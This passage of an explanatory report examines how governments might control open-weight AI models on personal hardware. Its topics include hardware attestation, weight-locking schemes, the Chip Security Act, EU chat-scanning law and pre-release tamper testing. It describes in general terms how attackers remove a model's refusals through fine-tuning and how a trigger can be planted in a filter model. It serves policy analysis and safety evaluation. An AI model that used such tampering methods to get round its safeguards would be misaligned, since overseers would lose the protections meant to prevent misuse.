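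Finally, the owner has physical access to the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors in their possession, sometimes with inexpensive equipment, and chip makers' protections are often not meant to withstand physical attacks. Someone who extracts a chip's attestation key can produce false proofs until the manufacturer stops accepting that key. According to a commenter on the GPU post, an expert thinks Nvidia's attestation probably hasn't been tested much, so skilled attackers could well find a flaw.

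### How well have device locks worked?

A government could still require locked computers. Phones and game consoles show that manufacturers can build locks that last, though a single mistake can undo one.

Hobbyists began removing the iPhone's restrictions ("jailbreaking") within months of the first model's release in 2007. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up program built into every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple couldn't repair those phones because that program is permanently written into the chip. Newer iPhones have held up much better. According to the same commenter, nobody has published a jailbreak for a recent iPhone running recent software, even though doing so would bring prestige.

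Sony's PlayStation 3 ran only software with Sony's signature. The signing method required a new random number for every signature, but Sony reused the same one. Any two signatures therefore gave two equations with two unknowns, one of which was Sony's private key. Hackers explained this publicly in late 2010, four years after the console's launch, and people could soon sign programs that a PlayStation 3 would accept. But Microsoft's Xbox One went more than ten years without a public method for playing pirated games. Microsoft had also given owners a cheap, legitimate way to run their own programs, so hobbyists had less reason to attack it.

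Console makers encrypt new games and can cut off altered consoles from online play. A regulator of open weights would have neither advantage, because any computer can read the weights and their users don't need an online service. If a developer encrypted its weights, one person could still extract them from one device and share a copy that works on every unlocked machine. People already play copied console games this way, on PCs running software that imitates the console.

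Banknote detectors work on ordinary equipment without locking all of it. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, and color copiers that recognize it won't copy the note. In 2003 Adobe released a version of Photoshop with a different detector, supplied by a group of central banks. Other image editors, such as the free program GIMP, don't have one.

The US Secret Service attributed less than 1% of the counterfeit money it found in the United States in 1995 to digital equipment such as inkjet printers. By 2013 the share was nearly 60%. Home printers became much cheaper and better over that period, so the increase doesn't show that the detectors are useless. They probably stop an office worker who copies a banknote as a joke, but they did not stop people from counterfeiting money with ordinary printers.

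Banknotes are also unusually easy to detect, because there are few designs and the issuer adds a pattern for machines to find. Someone who removes a model's refusals is unlikely to add a mark identifying the change.

Gun parts don't carry one either. In early 2026, proposals in New York, California and Washington State would have required 3D printers to block designs for firearm parts. A printer typically receives a list of movements for its nozzle, and software would have to infer from these whether the object will be part of a gun or a harmless bracket. Many owners can also replace their printer's software, or build a printer from parts. The idea is too new for there to be evidence of whether it works, but the technical difficulty is much the same as with a GPU that receives only arithmetic.

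Operating systems can more easily pass on information the user provides. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as signed in October 2025, requires operating systems from January 2027 to ask for the user's age during setup and give apps an age bracket. Nobody checks the answer. It is too early to know how well the law works, but an age signal could help a parent who sets up a child's laptop, since a chat app could turn on its filter automatically. The signal would not restrict adults or affect programs that don't request it.

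### Keeping the weights unreadable

A developer could follow the console makers and never release readable weights. Researchers have explored several ways to do this.

#### Models locked to particular hardware

Clifford and colleagues tested two kinds of lock. Their "soft" locks make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. One version exploits the fact that some chips are designed to run models in which many weights are zero. The developer fine-tunes the model to work with an allowed share of zeros, p₁, and to fail with a forbidden share, p₂:

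loss = error(p₁) + λ × (ε − error(p₂))²

Training minimizes this loss. The first part keeps the error low at the allowed setting, and the second pushes the error at the forbidden setting toward a high target, ε. The number λ sets how much the second part counts.

In one test, an image classifier with ten categories was right 93% of the time at the allowed setting and 10% of the time with a quarter of its weights set to zero, which is no better than guessing. When the forbidden setting removed half of the weights, retraining for about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy. Retraining worked less well against the other image-model locks tested. A user can also imitate the missing hardware feature in software. For a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, this reduced the speed from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens a second, which many users could tolerate.

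"Hard" locks scramble a model's weights using a fingerprint of the device. One such fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to perform a long series of additions. This number has at most 20 bits, or about a million values. With the small image model that Clifford and colleagues used, each guess took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on the scrambling method. Trying every value would therefore take between 4 and 33 days on one processor, or less than eight hours on a hundred. Larger models would take longer. Another fingerprint uses the random state of a chip's memory when it powers up. It has more than 256 bits, which makes it impossible to guess in practice.

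An attacker may not need to guess the value. The clock fingerprint was identical for an RTX 3090 and an RTX A6000, so the owner of one card could publish it for everyone else. More fundamentally, Clifford and colleagues designed their locks to stop someone who has the model but not the right hardware. Their threat model leaves out attackers with physical access to the authorized device, which an ordinary user of a local model has. They also state that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

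#### Models split between a device and a server

In a split deployment, the developer publishes some of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its server. For every token a chatbot generates, the user's device has to send intermediate results to the server and wait for the server to send back its own. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, this adds 25 seconds to a 500-token answer.

Attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues report that this is easy when the hidden portion is small, and that nobody yet understands well how the difficulty grows with the size of the model and the share that is hidden. A developer could hide more of the model, but its server would then do more of the computation, and users would gain less from running the rest themselves.

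#### Computation on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could release an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt inputs for it. Users would run the model on their own machines but would first have to send each request to the developer, which could refuse to encrypt it.

The obstacle is model size. Casper and colleagues put the practical limit at tens of millions of parameters, hundreds of times smaller than a typical laptop model. Researchers have since worked with larger models, and *Cachemir* (2026) includes experiments on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Those experiments used a data center GPU, so they don't show that the technique is practical for everyday use.

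With *Cachemir*'s settings, all 8 billion weights of the Llama model would take up about 7 TB when encrypted, compared with 16 GB for the ordinary file. Each encrypted package holds up to 32,768 numbers and normally consists of two lists of 65,536 values with up to 1,763 bits each, or about 29 MB in total.

Extra hardware doesn't always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system was slower on eight consumer graphics cards than on four because the links between the cards limited its speed. Like most work in this field, *TurboFHE* is meant to protect users' private data, not a developer's model from its users.

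#### Why these are not open-weight releases

Casper and colleagues don't count any of these methods as open-weight releases, because users can't run the full model independently. With a split or encrypted model, a hospital would need the developer's server for every answer, and the model would stop working if the developer went out of business. A hardware-locked model can work offline, but only on machines the developer has chosen.

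Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could use such methods during a temporary stage, in which they watch how people use a model before releasing it fully. The protection would end with the full release.

### Sealed chips with a second processor

The most ambitious proposal of this kind would build enforcement into AI chips from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called FlexHEG, intended mainly for agreements between countries. It seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which can inspect and encrypt everything that goes in or out.

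If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It could also blow many microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. The guarantee processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if it doesn't get one. Whoever signs the updates could therefore change the rules on a chip even if someone else owns it. Depending on the configuration, the signer might be the owner alone or a group of governments.

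The feature most relevant to AI models is one Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A model could leave one sealed device only in encrypted form and run only on other approved devices, with its safeguards in place. The developer wouldn't see users' conversations, and users couldn't extract the weights or remove a filter. This solves several problems that defeat the simple certificate scheme, but the weights would no longer be open, and a developer could bypass the system entirely by publishing the weights as an ordinary file.

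Petrie and colleagues expect FlexHEG to govern only the most computing-intensive AI, because determined people will always find some chips without it. The hardware also can't detect a user's intent. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the calculation is the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge a significant potential for abuse, which they would reduce by requiring several major countries to approve any rule.

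A country that makes its own chips could leave such an agreement by producing ordinary ones again. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, a country would stay in if leaving gave it at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, an uncoordinated race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. A government that is more confident of winning, or less worried about catastrophe, might well leave.

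Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect high security to take several years to develop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules "conceptual" and recommends pursuing simpler controls in parallel, such as offline licensing, in which a chip needs a renewable license to keep working.

### The chip-security bills in Congress

American lawmakers are considering a much narrower requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to reveal whether advanced AI chips have been smuggled to places such as China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware,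 or physical measures such as periodic inspections.

Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips in time. Rehman also thinks a year is far too long to wait.

The strictest option would have chips signal their location. One way is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's request, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Bill Foster, a congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry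 Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had not publicly confirmed this.

In early December 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support for the plan on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his approval as the last one the plan needed.

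Nvidia itself has also begun to impose tracking on some customers. Faisal reports that in late November the company said it would require customers outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

Neither the bill nor Nvidia's software is designed to check which model a chip is running, and the bill covers only chips exported from the United States. But to prove its location reliably, a chip needs a protected key and firmware that its owner can't alter. A check on models would need both too, so location tracking could make such a check easier to add later.

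### Data centers and laptops

These schemes suit data centers much better than personal computers. A large data center has thousands of similar chips from a few manufacturers, and its operator could lose its business if it broke the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early versions of their system could rely on locks, tamper-evident seals and security cameras. Inspectors can check those in a data center, but could hardly do so in millions of homes.

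Many data center users rent their machines, so the operator can already decide what they may run. Special hardware is most useful when a government doesn't trust the operator.

The largest open-weight models need servers of this kind. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.4 TB, so sealed server chips could in principle control much of its full-speed use. But they would first have to replace the chips already in service, and customers could still buy from manufacturers that don't take part.

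On laptops, any requirement would take effect slowly. If people replace a fifth of their computers each year, 60% of the machines in use would still lack the check two years after it became standard on new ones. Anyone who wanted to avoid it could keep an old computer or buy one second-hand. Owners of new machines would need permission to run even harmless software, which raises serious objections about privacy and freedom.

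*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves open which chips should need the sealed design and whether consumer GPUs should be exempt. One possible compromise is to let a chip run any model but connect to only a limited number of other chips. Petrie and colleagues list a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses. Gamers and students would rarely notice such a limit, and it would make it harder to assemble a cluster for the largest models out of consumer cards. But it would not restrict any model that fits on a single card, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that such models match the frontier within a year.

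## What would compulsory checks cost in privacy and freedom?

A law could require every computer that can run a local model to run a safety check. The effect on the owner's privacy and freedom would depend mostly on what the check does. It could block a request on the device, report the request to someone, or prove to a remote server that the required software is running.

| What the check does | What leaves the device | What the owner loses |
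|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Nothing | Some answers and some choice of programs |
| Reports | The flagged text, and usually the owner's identity | The privacy of what they write |
| Proves compliance | A signed statement about the software | Access to services, if they change their own software |

One law could require a filter that blocks content, proof that the filter is still there, and reporting. A government that expects owners to remove the filter might demand the proof, and a software update is all it would take to make a blocking filter report too. But the three requirements raise different objections. Reporting has been debated by far the most, because it is what governments wanted from client-side scanning.

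### The case against scanning private devices

In most democracies, the police need a reason to search a particular person. Abelson and colleagues object that client-side scanning searches everyone, without a warrant or suspicion. A company that scans its own servers sees only what people have handed over to it, but a scanner on a phone could also read notes that the owner never meant to send.

They add that democracies protect people partly by making searches expensive. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. At that price, listening to a million people would cost $119 billion, so the police have to choose whom to investigate. A scanner already on every phone removes most of that cost.

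Another objection is that the scanner would be used to look for more kinds of content over time. Abelson and colleagues expect that courts might first order companies to block intimate pictures published without consent, which many people would welcome. Copyright owners could then ask for the same protection. EU officials had already discussed terrorism and organized crime alongside child abuse, and a harsher government could add photos of protest leaders. A company can promise to refuse such demands, but Apple had earlier moved its Chinese users' cloud data to data centers under a state-owned company's control and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

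The public would also struggle to find out what the scanner was looking for. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in many countries, so ordinary researchers can't inspect the pictures behind a list of hashes. Apple planned to include only images submitted from two jurisdictions, but two friendly governments could cooperate. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do with a list from Russia and Belarus. Someone could also alter a real abuse image until its hash matched that of a photo of the Tiananmen protests, then submit the altered image, and an auditor would see only an abuse image. Under Apple's plan, an employee would have looked at any flagged photos, so this trick would also have required that employee to be dishonest or intimidated.

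Scanning could make everyone's devices less secure, including those of people it never flags. The company that writes the scanner, the organizations that keep the list and the servers that send updates would all become targets for spies and criminals. French and Dutch police once took over EncroChat, a messaging app that drug dealers used, by getting its update server to send out a doctored version. Attackers could try the same with a scanner on a billion phones. An alert about nude pictures could also reveal a gay teenager's sexuality to their parents, or let a violent man find out that his partner is in touch with someone else.

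Finally, people who think they are being watched may censor themselves. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. The timing is consistent with fear keeping readers away but doesn't prove it. Typing a question about one's own life is much more personal than reading an encyclopedia, so the effect could be stronger for AI models.

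Determined offenders could avoid most of this loss of privacy and freedom. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on 1 July Text* points out that they can put images in a zip file or a presentation, or encrypt them before sending. Scanning would then mainly affect people who had no reason to evade it.

### The case for scanning

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) is the most careful defense. Levy and Robinson were technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency, GCHQ, but they did not speak for the government. They think both sides had been arguing about a problem that governments never properly described.

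Levy and Robinson begin with what scanning on company servers already achieves. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearinghouse that collects them, and passed 20,038 to local police forces. That year, British police arrested or questioned over 6,500 people for child abuse offenses and protected over 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson admit they can't tell which reports led to which arrests. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, stops a company from checking images on its servers.

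These figures can also support the critics, since about four out of five reports did not reach a local force. In *‘Danger to Democracy’*, Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, cites a 48% error rate that Germany's federal criminal police reported for 2024. A supporter could reply that 20,038 useful leads in a year justify a lot of sorting.

Levy and Robinson divide online child abuse into seven kinds of harm, from teenagers who willingly exchange pictures to adults who pay to watch live abuse, and argue that each needs its own response. Their best example is grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. A small language model on the child's phone could follow the conversation, warn the child when it becomes risky, and suggest reporting it to a human moderator. The company would see the messages only if the child agreed,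 and the child would have little reason to remove the software.

They also answer the main objections to systems that do report:

- **False accusations.** Several people check a report before it reaches the police, so an innocent picture with the wrong hash would rarely lead to an investigation.
- **New targets.** Child-protection organizations could agree on a single list and use cryptography to show that it contains only abuse images. Auditors with legal permission could inspect the images in private.
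- **Evasion.** Offenders who trade images would probably use modified apps that don't report honestly. Levy and Robinson accept this, but say that there are ways to make it harder.

The proposed audit would work well against secret additions to the list, but it would not stop a parliament from openly voting to add a new category. Levy and Robinson expect the legal and political problems to be harder than the technical ones, but they think both are solvable.

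ECLAG, an alliance of child-protection groups, and DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, note (2026) that online services have voluntarily searched for abuse images for more than a decade, with methods they describe as protecting privacy. The children in those images have a claim to privacy too, because each new copy exposes them again.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* rejects a comparison between client-side scanning and spyware. It calls the idea that a scanner gives attackers easy access to a phone "completely false and misleading", and notes that Apple already detects sensitive photos on people's devices. The objection is fair for a well-built scanner inside one app but too strong as a general rule, since China's Green Dam filter let websites take over people's computers.

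Abelson and colleagues maintain that their analysis holds no matter whom the system notifies, even if it only warns the user. That is hard to accept for their argument about surveillance, because the police learn nothing from a warning that only the user sees. Their worries about faulty code and later expansion still apply, because an update could turn the warning into a report.

### How the EU gave up compulsory scanning, for now

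In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to search for abuse images and grooming. The proposal named no technology for carrying out these detection orders, but Abelson and colleagues note that an encrypted service could comply only by scanning on users' devices or giving up end-to-end encryption.

Critics called the plan "Chat Control". The European Parliament adopted a much narrower version in 2023. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took two more years to agree on its position. Denmark tried to revive compulsory scanning while it chaired the Council in 2025, then dropped the idea because several governments strongly opposed it (Pingen, 2025, *CSAM Regulation*). The Council's position of November 26, 2025 contains no detection orders and would instead make permanent a temporary scheme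 that lets companies scan voluntarily.

Companies need such a scheme because the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, and a messaging company that scans its users' chats without an exception risks breaking the law. The existing exception was due to expire on April 3, 2026. Talks on the permanent law began on December 9, 2025, and ten days later the Commission proposed extending the exception by two years.

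Parliament wanted a shorter extension, until August 2027. It also wanted companies to look for grooming and previously unknown images only after someone had reported a specific case, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. The Council backed the Commission's version unchanged, and the two sides failed to agree in mid-March. On March 26 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception lapsed after April 3. Two days earlier, child-protection groups had warned in the IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) that children would feel the consequences "from day one".

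The gap lasted until July. Parliament voted on July 9 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the exception, and the governments then adopted the new version, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported on July 23. The new version is valid until April 3, 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan voluntarily.

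The permanent law was still unsettled in early December 2026. Parliament wants compulsory searches limited to suspects, while the Council wants voluntary searches that can cover everyone.

| Position | Whom a service could search | Who decides | Encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Users of a service that receives an order | A court or independent authority | Included |
| Council, November 2025 | Everyone on a service that chooses to scan | The company | Excluded |
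| Parliament, 2026 | Individual suspects, for known images only | A judge | Excluded |

At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover new images and grooming as well as known images, according to a leaked German cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (anoni.net community, 2026). Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, says any law allowing mass surveillance would fail in court, as reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

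Negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted messages out. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a document leaked on December 1 in which Ireland, the Council's current chair, proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon scanning without suspicion. The next round of talks was due on December 8. If it fails, the temporary rules continue.

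### When "voluntary" scanning is hard to refuse

Critics believe the Council's version could bring back compulsory scanning indirectly. The American digital-rights group EFF notes that this version would require services to take "all reasonable mitigation measures" against abuse, and that it lists voluntary scanning as a possible measure.

Suppose a regulator decides that a messaging service is risky, and the company's proposal to limit messages from strangers and add a button for reporting abuse is judged inadequate. The company could develop something else, at unknown cost, or start scanning, which the law already recognizes. Nobody has ordered it to scan, but scanning may be the only option it can be confident the regulator will accept. EFF argues that an activity stops being voluntary once it is part of a legal duty to manage risk.

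The Council's text says that it imposes no duty to detect anything, as Breyer acknowledges, and EFF accepts that courts might treat scanning as optional. A company would have a good argument in court for not scanning, but it might scan anyway to avoid a fight with its regulator.

EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026) warns that, under the Council's approach, a secure service could count as risky because it is private. It might then have to check users' ages with an identity document or a face scan before letting them send a message.

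The same thing could happen with local models. A law might require operating system makers to reduce the risks of AI, with no mention of filters. Apple or Microsoft could respond by blocking unapproved models on every new computer, since a block is easy to show to a regulator. The computer's owner would be no freer than if the law had required the block, and might find it harder to challenge because a private company had chosen it.

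### What courts have decided

The European Court of Human Rights considered a related duty in *Podchasov v. Russia* in February 2024. Russian law required messaging services to store the content of everyone's messages for six months and to help the security services decrypt them. The security service had told Telegram to help it read the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it couldn't do this for its end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for all users.

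The court ruled that Russia had violated the right to private life. It objected to the storage of everyone's messages and to the weak safeguards on official access. It also found the duty to decrypt disproportionate, because it risked weakening protection for people who had done nothing wrong. The court's case law applies in 46 countries, including every member of the EU.

A government could argue that client-side scanning is different because it leaves the encryption intact. An opponent would reply that the scanner still reads innocent people's private messages, just before they are encrypted. The court's concern about people not under suspicion favors the opponent, but the case did not involve scanning on a device, so it doesn't settle the question.

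Courts can also act too late to prevent harm. The EU's top court did not strike down a 2006 law on storing communications records until 2014. Abelson and colleagues cite that law as a reason not to rely on legal limits alone once a scanner is in place.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons. Federal law requires online services to report child abuse images they discover, but not to look for them. This helps prosecutors argue that scanning is a private decision. If Congress made scanning compulsory, companies would be searching on the government's behalf, and the Fourth Amendment would apply.

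Strong government encouragement can make a private company's search count as a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to drug tests that federal rules allowed, but did not require, private railroads to carry out. The government had removed the legal obstacles to the tests, made clear that it wanted them done and claimed a share in the results. American courts could therefore treat scanning as a government search if a regulator pressured companies to do it "voluntarily".

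When railway unions sued the US government over mandatory drug and alcohol tests for railway workers, the Supreme Court upheld the tests. It allowed them without warrants or individual suspicion because an impaired train driver can kill many people. A government could make a similar argument for checks on AI, citing biological weapons, but its case would be weaker if the results went to the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and passed positive results to the police.

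Supporters of scanning can also cite *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). The Court decided that a chemical test was not a search because it revealed only whether a powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine. The same reasoning might cover a highly accurate match with a known abuse image. It would not cover a filter that flags prompts about viruses, because such prompts are usually legal and reporting one would reveal what the person was thinking about.

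### Reporting prompts that nobody else receives

A prompt to a local model is more like a diary entry than a message. People ask about an illness they haven't told their family about, a crime they have witnessed or a marriage they are thinking of leaving. Some choose a local model because no company will see the question. Apple's scanner would have checked only photos on their way to its servers, whereas compulsory reporting of local prompts would send a stranger text that would otherwise have stayed on the user's device.

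Messaging companies often justify scanning by saying that they refuse to carry illegal material and that users accepted their terms. That justification doesn't cover someone who runs a model alone at home, because they aren't using anyone's service. Parliament's preferred approach, searching suspects on a judge's order, would also be hard to apply, because no company is in a position to search the suspect's prompts. The police would have to seize the computer or break into it, which they can already do in many countries with a warrant.

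Levy and Robinson's best argument for scanning mostly doesn't apply to local models. Their warning system works because a child who is being groomed wants protection, but a person who asks a local model how to make a weapon wants the answer, and there is no victim on the device to warn. That person is more like the offenders who Levy and Robinson expect will use modified apps. The argument does apply when the owner is the one at risk, such as when a model helps an elderly person recognize a fraudulent message.

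A flagged prompt would also make poor evidence. Levy and Robinson oppose systems that tell the police an AI finds someone suspicious but provide no illegal content. They doubt that such a tip would justify surveillance or an arrest. A report on a prompt would at least include the text, but a question about how nerve agents work, unlike a known abuse image, is not illegal in itself. It could come from a student, a novelist or a murderer, and investigators would have to look into the person's life to find out which. With about a million false alarms a day, as in the earlier example, they could do this for very few people.

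A reporting duty could be easier to justify if it covered only machines that pose unusual risks, such as clusters large enough to run the strongest models. Companies and universities own most of these, and their employees already expect some monitoring at work. But university researchers would still have reason to worry about who reads their questions.

### Blocking without reporting

If a filter blocks a request without reporting it or keeping a log on the device, most of the surveillance objection disappears. False alarms put nobody under suspicion, and a violent partner gets no alert. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment would probably do little to restrict such a filter, since the government would learn nothing from it.

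But owners would have to believe this. If they suspected that the filter was secretly reporting, they might censor themselves just as much. A developer could publish the filter's code and give it no internet access, so outside experts could confirm that it sends nothing. But a compulsory filter would have to be locked, and owners who can't replace the software have to trust that later updates won't add reporting.

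The secrecy problem is also smaller than with abuse images. A government could publish the written policy that a filter applies, and anyone could test the filter with their own prompts. But neither the policy nor an audited list of examples would fully predict the filter's behavior. Abelson and colleagues warn that someone can hide a trigger in a machine-learning model during training, so that the model also reacts to an unrelated target. They also expect more errors for speakers of minority languages. If the training data included Albanian slang for drugs but little ordinary Albanian text, the filter might block harmless questions from Albanian speakers.

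What remains is the objection that people should control their own computers. A compulsory filter would let the government decide which questions a machine may answer for its owner, even when nobody else is involved. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information without interference by public authorities, though governments may restrict it for reasons such as public safety. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home. It later allowed states to punish people for possessing child abuse images, so privacy at home has limits there too. (Whether model weights themselves count as protected speech is a separate question.)

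People accept some restrictions on machines they own. New cars in the EU, for example, must warn drivers who exceed the speed limit, but drivers can switch the system off. An AI filter that owners could switch off would take away very little freedom, but it would be voluntary. Owners would lose more freedom as the filter became harder to switch off.

Locks also tend to restrict more than the law requires. In the mid-2010s, American rules required makers of Wi-Fi routers to stop users from changing radio settings in ways that could cause interference. TP-Link responded by blocking all alternative router software, including programs that people used to improve security. In a 2016 settlement with the Federal Communications Commission over a different violation, TP-Link agreed to look into allowing such software again. A computer maker that had to stop people from removing an AI filter would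 be tempted to do the same, because locking the whole machine is simpler than locking one part of it.

How much compulsory checks would restrict people depends on the danger they target. A filter that blocked only detailed instructions for growing a pathogen would rarely affect most people. But to make even this filter compulsory, manufacturers would have to lock computers so that owners couldn't remove it, and a later government could use the same lock to block something else.

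### Proving compliance

Remote attestation reveals less than a report does, because a chip can confirm that it is running an approved operating system without disclosing any prompts. Direct anonymous attestation, a cryptographic method available since 2004, also lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is.

If the proof included the fingerprint of every model on the computer, the server's operator would learn which ones the owner uses. People fine-tune models for subjects such as religion, sexuality and mental health, so a list of someone's models could be as revealing as a list of their books. A proof showing only that the computer has the required filter would avoid this.

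The greater burden falls on people who change their own software. Some banking apps already refuse to run on phones with an alternative operating system, even one designed to be more secure. In 2023 Google proposed letting websites request signed proof of a visitor's device and software. Critics feared that websites would use it to shut out less common browsers and operating systems, and Google abandoned the plan that November.

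A compulsory scheme for AI could do the same on a larger scale. Because a local model works without a server, the scheme would have to require the proof for something else the owner needs, such as online banking, software updates or an internet connection. People who installed Linux or kept an old laptop could lose access to these even if they had never run a dangerous model. Anyone who wanted to misuse a model could still keep one approved computer for the bank and run the model on another that never goes online.

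## What can the law require before weights are published?

A law can require a developer to disclose what it knows about a model's risks, to test the model, or to withhold a model that fails, all without restricting what people can run on their own computers. As of late 2026, the European Union requires developers to test the largest models, California requires disclosure, and China requires developers to register certain releases. No US federal law requires a developer to test a model for safety before publishing its weights.

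### The last decision that one party makes

Before publication, the developer controls every copy of the weights. It can delay the release, retrain the model, offer it only on its own servers or abandon it. A regulator who wants any of these has to persuade or compel a single company, and few companies can train a leading model. After publication, the regulator would have to deal with everyone who has downloaded the file, many of them anonymous or abroad.

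If a regulator holds up a harmless model for three months, users lose that time with it, but if the regulator clears a dangerous one, no later order can bring back the copies people have downloaded. This is a good reason to test models before release, but a weaker reason to block one when people can already download another of similar ability.

A government could also require data filtering at this stage, but it would have to define which knowledge to remove and find a way to check.

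### Testing the model that an attacker would have

A developer who tests only the version it plans to ship mostly learns how well the model refuses harmful requests, but an attacker will use a modified version. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to measure what a model can do after tampering. The technical reports on most leading open-weight models don't include this test.

A useful test would have five steps:

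1. Choose an attacker to imitate, with a stated budget and level of skill.
2. Remove the model's refusals.
3. Train the model further on the dangerous subject, and give it tools an attacker would have, such as web search.
4. Measure how well the altered model performs tasks that matter in a real attack.
5. Do the same with the best open-weight models already available.

The last step makes it possible to estimate what the release would add:

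added capability = new model's best score after tampering − best score of any available model after tampering

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model scores 10 out of 100 on a set of virology tasks because it refuses most of them. After tampering, it scores 62, while the best existing open model scores 58. The model looks harmless on the ordinary test, but the tampering test shows that it is capable and would add 4 points to what people can already get.

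OpenAI ran a test much like this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025) described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as dangerous as they could in two fields. In biology, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let the model browse the web. In cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find hidden text.

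Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models but did not substantially exceed what they could already do. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to publish the weights.

The attack was demanding because few outsiders could match OpenAI's training tools and staff, but the decision rule was less so. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured its model against a changing standard, under its own internal framework and without external oversight. Outside experts did review the method, but OpenAI made the decision itself.

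A law that compares each new model with the best one already available has a serious problem, because the baseline can rise with every release. If a regulator allows each release to be 4 points better than the best model available, ten releases can add 40 points without any of them failing. A fixed ceiling would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how much capability is too much. A regulator could use both, applying the ceiling to every model and the comparison to models below it.

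Few developers have publicly followed OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, and Özcan and colleagues found no comparable evaluations from either. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing the results.

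Turning the test into a legal duty would take more technical work. Casper and colleagues point out that the field has no standard procedure for it. Most studies test only fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by merging models or deleting parts of a model. An automated search over many attack settings, like TamperBench's, would help. But any result shows only the minimum that attackers can do to the safeguards, because the test ends on release day and attackers can keep inventing better methods for years.

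### Releasing in stages

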